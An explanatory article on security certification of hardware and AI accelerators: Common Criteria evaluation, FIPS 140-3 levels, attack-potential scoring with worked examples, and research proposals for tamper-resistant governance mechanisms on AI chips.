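# Third-party certification of AI systems and compute hardware

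## What a security certificate is and who issues it

In third-party certification, an organisation independent of both maker and buyer examines a product against written requirements, and a recognised authority issues a certificate on the result. Governments have used it for computer security since the 1980s, and it now covers smartcards, firewalls, operating systems and the cryptographic modules that hold keys. Researchers have proposed extending it to AI systems and to AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. What such a certificate could establish depends on how the existing regimes work. The main regime for IT products in general is the Common Criteria (CC), the international standard ISO/IEC 15408.

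Security certification is needed because a government agency that buys a router, for example, cannot audit the router's internals and has to rely on someone who has. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes the certification process, drawing on his work evaluating network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. His account reflects one laboratory under one national scheme, but he ties each point to the public record.

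### The parties and the security target

An evaluation involves a vendor, a laboratory and an authority. For a smartcard chip certified in April 2026, the vendor was Infineon Technologies, which developed the chip and applied for the certificate. TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory in Essen, evaluated the chip. Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, then reviewed the evaluation, issued the certificate and published its findings in *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026). The vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory, while the authority monitors each evaluation so that laboratories apply the criteria consistently. The standard covers only the evaluation, which ends in a verdict of pass or fail, and leaves certificates and the rules for issuing them to the national or European scheme.

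The vendor first specifies what will be evaluated. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines this target of evaluation (TOE) as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its manuals. The TOE may be a whole product, several products together, or one component, such as the cryptographic co-processor inside a chip. Everything outside the TOE, including the rest of the same product, belongs to the operational environment. The standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. That matters because official catalogues often list certified items under the name of the commercial product.

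Next the vendor writes the security target, which sets out the security claims for this one product. It opens with the security problem, which covers the assets to be protected, the threats to them, and the assumptions about where the product will run. It then divides the solution between the TOE and its environment. For the TOE, the vendor lists functional requirements, such as authenticating every user before granting access, and assurance requirements, which set how thoroughly the developer and the laboratory must show that the product meets the functional ones. Both kinds come from catalogues in the standard so that readers can compare security targets.

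The assumptions deserve a close reading because evaluators treat them as true and do not test them. The Common Criteria gives examples, including that the equipment stands in a restricted area, that users do not write down their passwords, and that the TOE will sit inside a device with a hardware root of trust, the small piece of hardware and code from which a device's identity and start-up checks derive. Evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, and no vendor may assume anything about the behaviour of the TOE itself. A vendor can still keep a great deal out of the evaluation by assuming that something outside the TOE handles it. In one case Patel describes, a security target leaves user authentication to a company's central directory, which turns a security function into an assumption. He argues that each such transfer may be sensible, but that enough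 of them leave little to evaluate.

Vendors often build the security target on a protection profile, a reusable set of threats, assumptions and requirements for a whole class of products. Working groups of buyers, developers, evaluators and academics can write these profiles. Infineon based its security target on a 2014 profile for security chips.

### What the laboratory does

The laboratory evaluates the security target first, because a product cannot pass if the claims in that document are incomplete or contradictory. Evaluators then review the vendor's specification of the product's security interfaces, its design description, the records that tie the version number to the actual build, and the delivery procedures. More demanding evaluations also cover the source code or circuit drawings, and the physical security of the developer's sites.

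Evaluators begin testing by following the vendor's installation guide to put the product into its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. If the guide does not produce that configuration, customers cannot reproduce it either. The evaluators also repeat some or all of the developer's tests and add their own. Patel describes two such tests for a router. In one, the evaluator offers one encryption algorithm at a time and watches the network traffic to see which ones the device accepts. This can reveal, for example, that the security target lists twelve combinations of algorithms but the device supports nine. In the other, the evaluator presents a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates to see whether the device rejects it.

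Some results are hard to prove even when the product behaves correctly. For example, when a device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why, so part of the evidence has to come from the evaluator's notes.

The laboratory also looks for weaknesses. The standard governs this search through a family of requirements called AVA_VAN, whose levels, from 1 to 5, set how capable an attacker the evaluators must consider. Evaluators measure capability by attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. A product can still pass with what the Common Criteria call "residual vulnerabilities", which are flaws that an attacker with the anticipated attack potential could not exploit in the intended environment but a stronger attacker could.

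At the end the laboratory sends the authority an evaluation technical report, with a justification for every verdict. The authority's reviewers question it, and if they accept it they issue the certificate. The technical report stays confidential, but the public gets the certification report and the security target, often in a shortened version.

### Graded levels and exact conformance

Buyers are most likely to have seen the evaluation assurance level (EAL), a grade from 1 to 7 for the depth of the evaluation. Each level is a predefined package of assurance requirements. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines the levels as follows.

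| Level | Name | AVA_VAN level | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 1 | None named; evaluators search public sources for weaknesses and test |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | 4 | Moderate |
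| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | High |

Higher levels mainly require more evidence. A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. At EAL4 it examines the implementation, and this is the highest level that a vendor is likely to reach economically with an existing product line. EAL7 requires formal, mathematical descriptions of the design, which in practice limits it to products with a narrow security function. A higher level does not always assume a stronger attacker, since EAL3 assumes the same one as EAL2, and EAL7 the same one as EAL6. The level also does not indicate which functions the laboratory examined. Each vendor writes its own security target, so two firewalls at EAL4 may be certified against quite different claims.

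Vendors can also raise single components above the level the package requires, which the standard calls augmentation. The Infineon chip holds EAL5 with ten additions, so a buyer who sees only the grade misses much of what was evaluated. One addition, AVA_VAN.5, means the evaluators considered a stronger attacker than EAL5 alone requires. Nine of the ten additions are steps from EAL5 to EAL6, and the only step missing is a formal model of the security policy. Since the standard does not recognise "EAL6 minus one component", the chip as a whole stays at EAL5, while a defined part of its security functions holds the full EAL6.

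The United States scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has replaced assurance levels with exact conformance, under which a security target contains the requirements of a protection profile and nothing else. The vendor may choose only among options that the profile permits. Older forms of conformance are looser. Strict conformance lets a vendor add requirements, and demonstrable conformance accepts a different solution that is at least as restrictive as the profile's.

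Exact conformance to a profile makes products in a category easier to compare, because they all face the same requirements and largely the same tests, but it is also rigid. If the profile demands local storage for audit logs and the appliance has none, Patel notes, no argument will help, and the evaluation waits for a new firmware release or ends. Evaluators do not examine features that the profile omits. A vendor cannot opt for a more demanding evaluation either, because the standard does not allow a security target that claims exact conformance to augment an EAL. A new class of product, such as an AI accelerator, cannot be evaluated this way until someone has written a profile for it. Under graded evaluation, a vendor could start at once by writing its own security target, with claims that suited the vendor.

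### Cryptographic modules under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, creates signatures and stores keys. Accredited laboratories test each module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart then validate it through a joint programme at one of four security levels, which differ in physical protection, among other things. The main difference from the Common Criteria is that FIPS 140-3 sets the requirements itself, whereas a Common Criteria vendor states its own claims or adopts those of a profile.

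Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certification data at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, says in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) that a FIPS 140 certificate covers only the module within its defined boundary, not the application or system around it. A backup server could contain a validated module and still write an unencrypted copy of every file to a second disk. The validation would remain correct because the module worked properly whenever the server used it.

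Both regimes apply in US procurement. NIAP requires a separate NIST certificate for each cryptographic algorithm a vendor claims, if NIST runs a validation programme for that algorithm. Patel reports that evaluations stall when a certificate does not match the product under evaluation. The certificate may cover the software library but not the key size in the security target, or the vendor may have earned it on a different processor or before the latest patch. The laboratory cannot resolve these mismatches by testing the algorithm itself.

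### Origins, recognition and the European scheme

The US Department of Defense published the first widely used criteria in 1983, in a document known as the Orange Book. It ranked systems in classes from D up to A1. Each class paired a fixed set of security features with a fixed depth of scrutiny, which suited military operating systems better than other products. At the start of the 1990s, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which separated the features from the depth of scrutiny. The vendor described what the product did in a security target, and evaluators graded their confidence in the product on a separate scale. Later in the decade, North American and European governments merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which ISO adopted in 1999.

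Editions of the standard overlap for years, so a buyer has to check which one a certificate was issued under. The 2022 edition brought exact conformance into the main text, and ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of the part that contains the assurance levels, which keeps all seven. New US-style evaluations can still use version 3.1, which preceded the 2022 edition, until 31 December 2026, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the evaluation laboratory atsec.

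More than thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members accept one another's certificates so that vendors need not repeat the evaluation in every market. This recognition covers only assurance components up to EAL2, procedures for repairing flaws, and evaluations against profiles that the members developed together. For the Infineon chip, the other members recognise the certificate only for EAL2 and the flaw procedures, and are not obliged to accept the laboratory's assessment of its resistance to highly capable attackers. The same limit would apply abroad to an accelerator certified at a high level in one country.

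The European Union created its own scheme, EUCC, by a regulation of January 2024. It evaluates products against the Common Criteria and reserves certification at the assurance level "high" for national authorities such as the German BSI. The certificate's holder must monitor the product, report vulnerabilities found later and maintain a procedure for disclosing them. Certificates expire, in the chip's case after five years.

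### What one certificate covers

A Common Criteria certificate, such as one for an Infineon chip used in a bank's payment cards, means that an accredited laboratory examined a specific version of the product in a specific configuration. The laboratory used a specified method to evaluate the product against specific security claims, and an authority reviewed the work.

"This version" covers four chip identifiers at one design step, with either of two firmware releases. A card with later firmware falls outside the certificate until Infineon has the change assessed, even if the new firmware fixes a flaw. When someone finds a weakness in a certified product, the developer may, under the Common Criteria, fix the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the weakness. Either change can invalidate the earlier evaluation result.

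The chip has more than one configuration, because customers can order it with various software libraries and with some of its co-processors switched off. The laboratory tested the configurations that the report lists. The card manufacturer must meet other conditions by protecting the loader, the program that writes software onto the chip, and permanently disabling it after use. The chip's evaluation did not establish whether any particular manufacturer does this.

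The claims cover the chip's resistance to physical probing, manipulation, induced malfunctions and key leakage. They do not cover the bank's payment application, the shop's terminal or the bank's servers. Whoever writes the card's software has to handle the keys properly. Infineon can offer guidance on this but no concrete security requirements, because it does not know what the software will need. The claims also exclude the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The German BSI did not rate it, and cautions that functions below a security level of 120 bits need a check against their intended use. For RSA, a common public-key method, the report sets that threshold at 2,800-bit keys, but the evaluation covered RSA encryption only for keys up to 2,112 bits.

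The laboratory repeated the developer's tests, added others and attacked the chip. No attack within the "high" attack potential succeeded. The catalogue of smartcard attacks that guided this work is confidential, so the bank cannot see which attacks the evaluators tried. The result holds as of the day of issue, 27 April 2026. Because attack methods improve, the German BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, for anyone who needs current results for risk management. The BSI also states explicitly that it does not guarantee or endorse the product.

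Under the Common Criteria, the bank, as the buyer, should still check that the threats in the security target match the threats it faces, that its environment meets the stated conditions, and that its staff follow the vendor's guidance. If any of these checks fails, the bank cannot rely on the assurance.

A bank that wants the card's software covered as well as the chip can ask for a composite evaluation, in which a laboratory examines the software together with the certified chip and reuses the earlier results. The software may rely only on chip functions that the original evaluation covered. This technique suits products built in layers, where the upper layer depends on the lower but the lower does not depend on the upper. The 2022 edition describes the difficulties of evaluating components that serve each other across a network, or that share one device without separation, but provides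 no dedicated technique for doing so. A server in which accelerators, processors and network cards constantly exchange data is more like these cases than like a smartcard.

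## What the standards demand of tamper-resistant hardware

People use "tamper-resistant" for three properties. A tamper-evident device shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive device acts when someone opens it, for example by erasing its keys. A device that is tamper-resistant in the strict sense is hard to open or probe usefully. A certificate may require one of these properties without the others. For AI hardware, the difference matters most when the hardware is supposed to report on or limit the company that runs it, because that company can take as long as it likes to open the machines.

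### The four physical levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which prescribes physical features level by level.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components; no barrier against an attacker |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering; an enclosure that hides the interior |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests showing that they do no harm |
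| 4 | A surrounding envelope that detects penetration and erases the keys; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; protection against deliberately induced faults |

Level 2 requires tamper evidence, which helps only if someone inspects the seals. At level 3, the module must also erase its secrets when someone opens a cover or door, but an attacker who cuts through a wall of the enclosure may not trigger the erasure. Level 4 also requires an envelope that detects such cuts and triggers the erasure.

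Physical security is one of eleven areas that the laboratory rates, and the module's overall level is the lowest it earns in any of them. A module at overall level 2 may have level 3 physical protection, so a buyer has to look up the physical security rating separately. The levels mainly describe features the module must have and do not quantify the effort needed to defeat them, as the Common Criteria is meant to do.

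### Detection, notification and resistance in the Common Criteria

Part 2 of the Common Criteria contains a family of functional requirements for physical protection, FPT_PHP, with three components. Under FPT_PHP.1, passive detection, a person must be able to detect tampering by inspecting the product or running a check. FPT_PHP.2 also requires the product to alert a designated user automatically. FPT_PHP.3 requires the product to resist tampering by responding automatically, so that its other security functions stay in force.

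The standard leaves blanks in FPT_PHP.3 for the attack scenarios and for the parts of the product that must resist them. Whoever writes the security target or protection profile fills these in, so two products whose certificates list FPT_PHP.3 may resist different attacks.

FPT_PHP.3 also does not include the other two components, so a chip can meet it without keeping any trace of a failed tampering attempt. An inspector who wants to know whether an operator has interfered with a chip would need the chip to meet FPT_PHP.1 or FPT_PHP.2 as well.

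The AVA_VAN level, not any of the three components, sets the strength of the attacker that the hardware must resist. The draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) covers platforms built on a "tamper-resistant" processor and places their protection at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

### How evaluators score an attack

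Evaluators express attack potential in points, and two documents from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, set out the current European rules. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) covers security chips. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers larger equipment that relies on a protective enclosure, such as the hardware security modules in which banks and cloud companies keep cryptographic keys. The EU's certification group endorsed both in March 2025. ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists the chip version as applicable, with a date of 16 December 2025.

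Both documents divide an attack into two phases. In identification, an attacker finds the attack, demonstrates it and writes a step-by-step script. In exploitation, a different attacker uses the script against another unit. Evaluators score each phase and add the two scores. The general Common Criteria method does not divide attacks this way, but smartcard buyers need the division because an attack that took experts months to develop may take an amateur an afternoon once the script is on the internet. Under the rules, evaluators assume that the first attacker shares everything. ENISA describes this as the worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

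For chips, the score depends on six factors:

- **Time** earns up to 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. An evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one chip, so longer times are extrapolations, which must rest on measurements.
- **Expertise** runs from layman to several experts in different fields. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, and an expert can devise a new one.
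- **Knowledge of the product** runs from public information to design data that only a few individuals at the developer can reach.
- **Access** depends on how many samples the attacker uses up.
- **Equipment** depends mostly on purchase price. Tools up to €10,000 are "standard", those up to €200,000 "specialised", and anything dearer "bespoke". A high-end GPU card counts as standard.
- **Open samples** are special units on which the evaluator can run test programs or switch off certain countermeasures. They earn points only in identification, because a real attacker in the field would not have them.

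The rules for security boxes differ in two ways. They score samples by whether the samples work fully, partly or not at all, and apply a multiplier for larger numbers of samples. They also add a "window of opportunity", which reflects how long the attacker needs with the device and the risk of detection.

A product reaches an AVA_VAN level only if every workable attack that the evaluators find scores at least the threshold for that level.

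| AVA_VAN level | Attack potential resisted | Threshold for chips | Threshold for security boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basic | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | 21 | 16 |
| 4 | Moderate | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | High | 31 | 35 |

The two columns use different scales, so 26 points for a chip does not represent the same effort as 26 points for a box. The same tool can also score differently. A high-end focused ion beam, which cuts and adds wires inside a chip, is bespoke equipment under the chip rules, while the box rules list ion-beam systems as specialised.

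The totals are less exact than they look. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out. The developer can challenge their figures, and the certification body decides if they disagree. The price bands and lists of tools also need regular revision, because equipment becomes cheaper and easier to obtain. A chip that scored 31 points one year may score less a few years later, even if the chip has not changed.

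### A worked example

In this invented example, an attacker fires a laser at a server's root-of-trust chip during start-up, making the chip skip a signature check and accept altered firmware. Under the chip rules, the attack might score as follows.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted, under a non-disclosure agreement: 2 | Public: 0 |
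| Access | Fewer than 10 chips: 0 | Fewer than 10 chips: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | None: 0 | Not applicable |
| **Total** | **13** | **9** |

The sum is 22, which falls in the enhanced-basic band. If this is the easiest attack on the chip, the chip can pass at AVA_VAN.3 but fails at AVA_VAN.4.

If the designers add a metal shield that an attacker can cut only with a high-end focused ion beam, the equipment rating rises to bespoke in both phases, which adds 4 points. Operating the machine takes an expert even with a script, which adds 2 more. The total is now 28, enough for AVA_VAN.4.

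A change in access can have the same effect. Suppose instead the designers leave out the shield but make the chip disable itself when it senses a fault, so the attacker uses up 40 chips in each phase. That adds 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation, and the total is again 28. With both countermeasures, the total is 34 and the chip passes at AVA_VAN.5.

Sharing one master key across every chip can undo these gains. If an attacker extracts that key, ENISA allows no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key. A version of the attack that extracted such a key would score 13 against the original chip, which is below the basic threshold. With both countermeasures in place, it would score 17, which is enough only for AVA_VAN.2.

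Under the rules for security boxes, an attacker's physical possession of the device directly affects the score. In a second invented attack, someone drills through the protective mesh of a key-storage unit and taps the wires inside. Identification takes an expert up to a month (3 points for time and 2 for expertise), with restricted documents (2), one working test unit (2), specialised tools (3) and no risk of discovery (0), for a total of 12. Exploitation takes a proficient attacker up to a day (2 and 1), with public information (0), one unit in live service (4) and specialised tools (4). If the attacker is an intruder who needs several hours in someone else's data centre, the window of opportunity adds 3 points, which brings the overall score to 26, and the unit can pass at AVA_VAN.4.

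If the attacker owns the data centre, the guards work for the attacker and no one will interrupt the attack. The window of opportunity then adds nothing to the score, which drops to 23, and the same unit reaches only AVA_VAN.3. A rating that depends on guards and cameras therefore does not carry over to this case.

Small scoring errors can also move a product across a threshold. *Security certification and the impact of anti-tamper solutions*, a March 2026 trade article in Electronic Specifier, scores an attack that takes an expert more than a week with specialised equipment at 22 points. It uses the time score for attacks of under a week. The correct time score raises the total to 25, which changes the result from enhanced-basic to moderate.

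### The security-chip profile and the developer's sites

Most of the experience with this scoring comes from chips for bank cards and passports. Their usual protection profile is BSI-CC-PP-0084, which the German BSI certified in 2014. The Infineon chip described earlier follows it. The profile covers the threats of physical probing, physical manipulation, malfunction under abnormal conditions, leakage of secrets through power use or radiation, abuse of the manufacturer's test functions, and weak random numbers. It requires at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5.

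The profile includes FPT_PHP.3 and interprets "automatic response" to mean that countermeasures must work permanently, on the assumption that an attack could come at any time. This is because a chip cannot detect every attack on every one of its parts, especially when it has no power. The requirement therefore covers resistance to attacks but does not guarantee evidence or notification of them.

As with the Infineon chip, the profile makes others responsible for protection after delivery and for handling secrets in software. Eurosmart (2021), the European smartcard industry association, drafted a separate profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, with similar groups of requirements for malfunction, abuse, physical attack and leakage. In principle, this design is closer to an accelerator with a security block on the same silicon.

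The evaluation includes checks of the development site because the attack score depends on how well the developer guards its design data. An attack that needs closely guarded data can earn up to 9 points for knowledge, so ENISA requires a site audit before evaluators count information as sensitive or critical. The company that makes the chip's photographic masks counts as part of the developer's organisation, even if it is a subcontractor. If someone later steals the design files, the attack becomes easier even though the chips already in the field have not changed.

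Google's H1D3, a microcontroller built into phones, personal computers and servers, shows what an evaluation against this profile involves.

*Certification Report H1D3 Secure Microcontroller with Crypto Library v1.5.2* (Mujal, 2025), written for TrustCB, the Dutch certification body, describes the evaluation of a microcontroller that supports functions such as secure start-up and user authentication. Google developed the chip and sponsored the evaluation, and the laboratory SGS Brightsight in Delft carried it out. The chip was first certified in October 2023, and the June 2025 report covers its recertification after Google changed the cryptographic library. The chip is certified at EAL4 with three additions, including AVA_VAN.5.

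The evaluators spent 18 weeks on testing, 60% of that time on inducing faults and 40% on side channels, which are unintended signals such as power consumption. They found no exploitable vulnerability. For comparison, ENISA expects testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months.

The laboratory visited no sites for the evaluation and reused existing site certificates and audit reports. Its staff watched the developer's functional tests remotely because the laboratory did not always have the same equipment. Some tests ran on earlier versions of the chip and the library, and the evaluators judged that the differences did not affect the results. Reusing earlier evidence is normal in recertification, but it means that some of the evidence behind the 2025 certificate predates that year.

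The certificate is also limited to the hardware, the bootloader and version 1.5.2 of the library. It excludes some of the chip's cryptographic functions, including one mode of AES encryption that the previous certified configuration supported. Mujal adds that the chip is "critically dependent on the operational environment" for countermeasures against specific attacks, so developers writing software for it must follow the user guidance closely.

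### A certified chip inside a larger product

In a composite evaluation, ENISA calls the certified lower layer the platform and the layer on top the application. These terms are relative, so an operating system is the application when a laboratory evaluates it on a certified chip, but part of the platform when another laboratory later evaluates a payment program running on it.

The first laboratory prepares a report for the second, describing attacks and countermeasures that the public certification report omits. The second laboratory checks whether the application follows the platform's guidance and tests the two together. It may not repeat the platform evaluation. Its testing at AVA_VAN.5 usually takes one to three person-months. It must pay particular attention to platform functions that the first evaluation left out, and to cases where the application's developer ignored the guidance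 and built other countermeasures.

H1D3 comes with such a report, so a laboratory could evaluate Google's firmware together with the chip. Without that evaluation, the firmware has no certificate, even though the bootloader loads it together with the certified library. The certificate also doesn't cover a server board that the chip is soldered onto. A sound root-of-trust chip can check the signature on a processor's firmware at start-up but may have no way to detect a probe attached to the memory bus.

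European law creates a similar gap. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer can use an EUCC certificate to gain a presumption that a product meets the law's security requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation from the European standards bodies, warns that the act covers the full product for its entire life, while the target of evaluation may be only part of the product. If so, the manufacturer cannot claim the presumption until it closes the gap with a new or updated security target or protection profile.

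### The profiles nearest to a server

Two profiles are closer to data-centre hardware than the smartcard profile is. The broader one is NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (current version April 2026). It covers the hardware and firmware of servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets, and lists graphics processing units among the typical components. The operating system and everything above it are outside the target of evaluation.

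The core requirements concern firmware. The platform must not run firmware modified outside the authorised update process. The profile also lists a physical threat, in which an attacker with access to the machine uses probing, induced faults or side channels to defeat its protections or read customers' data.

How the platform must deal with that threat depends on the use case. The first is a server in a physically secure environment, where NIAP requires no additional physical protection because it assumes that the data centre supplies it. The second is a server with enhanced security requirements, for sites that do not protect the hardware or whose policies require more, and it adds physical protections to the server itself. A server that meets the second also meets the first, but not vice versa, so a buyer cannot tell from certification under the profile alone whether anyone examined the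 machine's resistance to physical attack.

Other assumptions apply more widely. NIAP assumes that administrators are trustworthy, and the profile does not require a platform to withstand a malicious one. NIAP also assumes that nobody compromised the hardware during manufacture or delivery, and that the roots of trust contain nothing malicious, "as their integrity cannot be verified". The profile excludes direct attacks by one customer's software on another's, but it covers leakage between customers through physical side effects.

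These assumptions are reasonable for an agency that buys servers and runs them for its own use. They fit badly when an outside party, such as a regulator, wants assurance about hardware that the operator might want to subvert. In that case, the administrator works for the potential attacker, and the secure building keeps others from interrupting an attack. The enhanced use case helps with the assumption about the building but keeps the one about administrators.

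The narrower profile covers a Dedicated Security Component, a separate piece of hardware with its own firmware that stores and uses keys and identities for a larger device. DSC iTC, an international group of vendors, laboratories and government agencies, wrote the profile and has issued version 2.1. The group's test instructions, *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024), list mobile devices first among the intended uses, but a server could also contain such a component.

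The profile requires every conforming component to have physical protection, so it does not rely entirely on the security of the surrounding building. However, it requires vulnerability analysis only at AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level, while the smartcard profile combines its physical requirement with AVA_VAN.5. Two components could therefore both claim physical protection even though they were evaluated against attackers of very different strength.

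The two profiles relevant to servers can also be used together. If a laboratory has already evaluated a server's security component under the narrower profile, or is doing so at the same time, the vendor may leave that component out of the platform evaluation. NIAP counts trusted platform modules, which are security processors for keys and start-up measurements, among these components if they are separate chips or firmware inside another component, but not if they are purely virtual.

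### Certificates and reviews for parts of data-centre chips

A vendor can obtain a certificate for a block of circuitry before it is built into a chip. In July 2022, TÜV Rheinland (2022) certified a set of AES encryption cores from Rambus, which licenses such designs to chipmakers. The certificate, at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, runs until July 2027 and applies to one hardware version in its evaluated configuration. A chipmaker that uses the cores gets a well-examined encryption engine, but the certificate does not cover the circuits that deliver keys to it or the memory that holds its output.

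The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme called S.A.F.E. Independent reviewers assess a product's security within a numbered scope, so that large customers do not each have to commission the same assessment. PUFsecurity (2026) announced that its root-of-trust block, PUFrt, passed a 2026 Scope 3 review that focused on fault injection and side-channel attacks. PUFrt generates and stores a chip's secret identity, and chipmakers can combine it with Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design for cloud servers.

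Buyers need the scope number because they cannot tell from the S.A.F.E. label alone whether the reviewers attacked the silicon. The announcement gives no attack scores, list of findings or testing time, so it supports a weaker conclusion than the H1D3 report does. A S.A.F.E. approval is also not a Common Criteria certificate and carries no AVA_VAN level.

These certificates and reviews cover a separate microcontroller, a set of encryption cores and a root-of-trust block, but not a whole AI accelerator. Some accelerator may hold a whole-chip certificate, but the existing regimes make partial coverage much easier to obtain. A FIPS 140-3 validation covers only the cryptographic module. The smartcard profile suits chips with a narrow security function. The computing-platform profile covers machines that can host an operating system or several applications, so a GPU would normally be evaluated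 as one component of a server.

A manufacturer could still write its own security target for a complete accelerator, and researchers have begun to draft requirements for one. Until a particular accelerator has been certified against such a target, a buyer told that it is "certified" should compare the name and boundary on the certificate with the chip itself. If the certificate names only a cryptographic module, the laboratory has not examined the processing cores, memory or links to other accelerators, where the AI computation takes place.

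## Design studies for certifying AI accelerators

Researchers have begun to describe what an accelerator would have to do, and which attacks it would have to withstand, before a regulator or foreign government could rely on it. Most approach the hardware from an AI governance perspective. Their studies contain designs, threat models and timetables, but few requirements that a laboratory could test as written.

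### What the hardware would have to prove

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI hardware to report on, limit or prove how someone uses it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the main kinds, drawing on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Some would report how a developer trained a model, including how much computation it took. Others would show which accelerators a developer had wired together, or where a chip was. Under offline licensing, a chip would compute only while it held a valid cryptographic licence.

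The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computation. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

A chip can support a claim about its location by answering a timed challenge. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds means that the signer is within 300 kilometres of the server. However, the timing locates whichever device holds the key, so the original chip could be anywhere if its owner extracts the key and puts it into another device near the server.

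Proving how much a chip has computed requires a counter and a clock that the chip's owner cannot reset. Even a perfect counter covers only one chip, and a large training run uses thousands, so whoever adds up the counts also has to know that the developer has not left out any chips it used.

Proving which code ran usually starts with remote attestation, in which a device signs a report that others can check remotely, stating which hardware and software it started with. This too depends on keeping a key secret, and researchers have forged such reports on commercial hardware. For all these claims, a certifier would therefore have to establish how hard it is for the chip's owner to extract the key or alter the circuits that use it.

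### The main designs

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early and influential proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. It calls for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating.

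Leading chipmakers already sell products with many of the necessary parts, but they do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gap, and expected tamper protection to be the hardest part.

How much protection a chip needs depends on how adversarial its owner is, and CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A minimally adversarial owner has little reason to interfere with the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a covert adversary as one that will cheat if it can do so undetected. Its example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to wrongly pass emissions tests. An open adversary attacks the hardware whether or not anyone notices.

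CNAS regards tamper-evident chips as a feasible next step, because they may be good enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. It also recommends that the US Commerce Department set the required security features for each export context after analysing who might attack the chips there. That analysis would supply much of the content of a protection profile.

James Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). In this design, a sealed enclosure holds the accelerator, all its memory and a second processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the second processor, which can inspect, block or encrypt it. If someone breaches the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secrets and ruins the accelerator, for example by blowing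 many microscopic fuses.

The second processor, later called the guarantee processor, accepts new rules only if an agreed number of parties have signed them. It could also stop the accelerator unless the owner installs an update about every three months. To prevent the signatories from imposing ever harsher rules, the design would let owners return to a permanently approved baseline, such as a limit on how many chips may work together.

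Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what a developer has already done, provided that nobody could open a large number of devices unnoticed. For promises about future use, they call for a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner who has decided to break the promise could otherwise break the seal and carry on computing.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling just one. Each block checks the licence and withholds some logic that the chip needs unless the licence is valid. Ansari reports that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The weakness is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface,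 with no protective boundary around them all.

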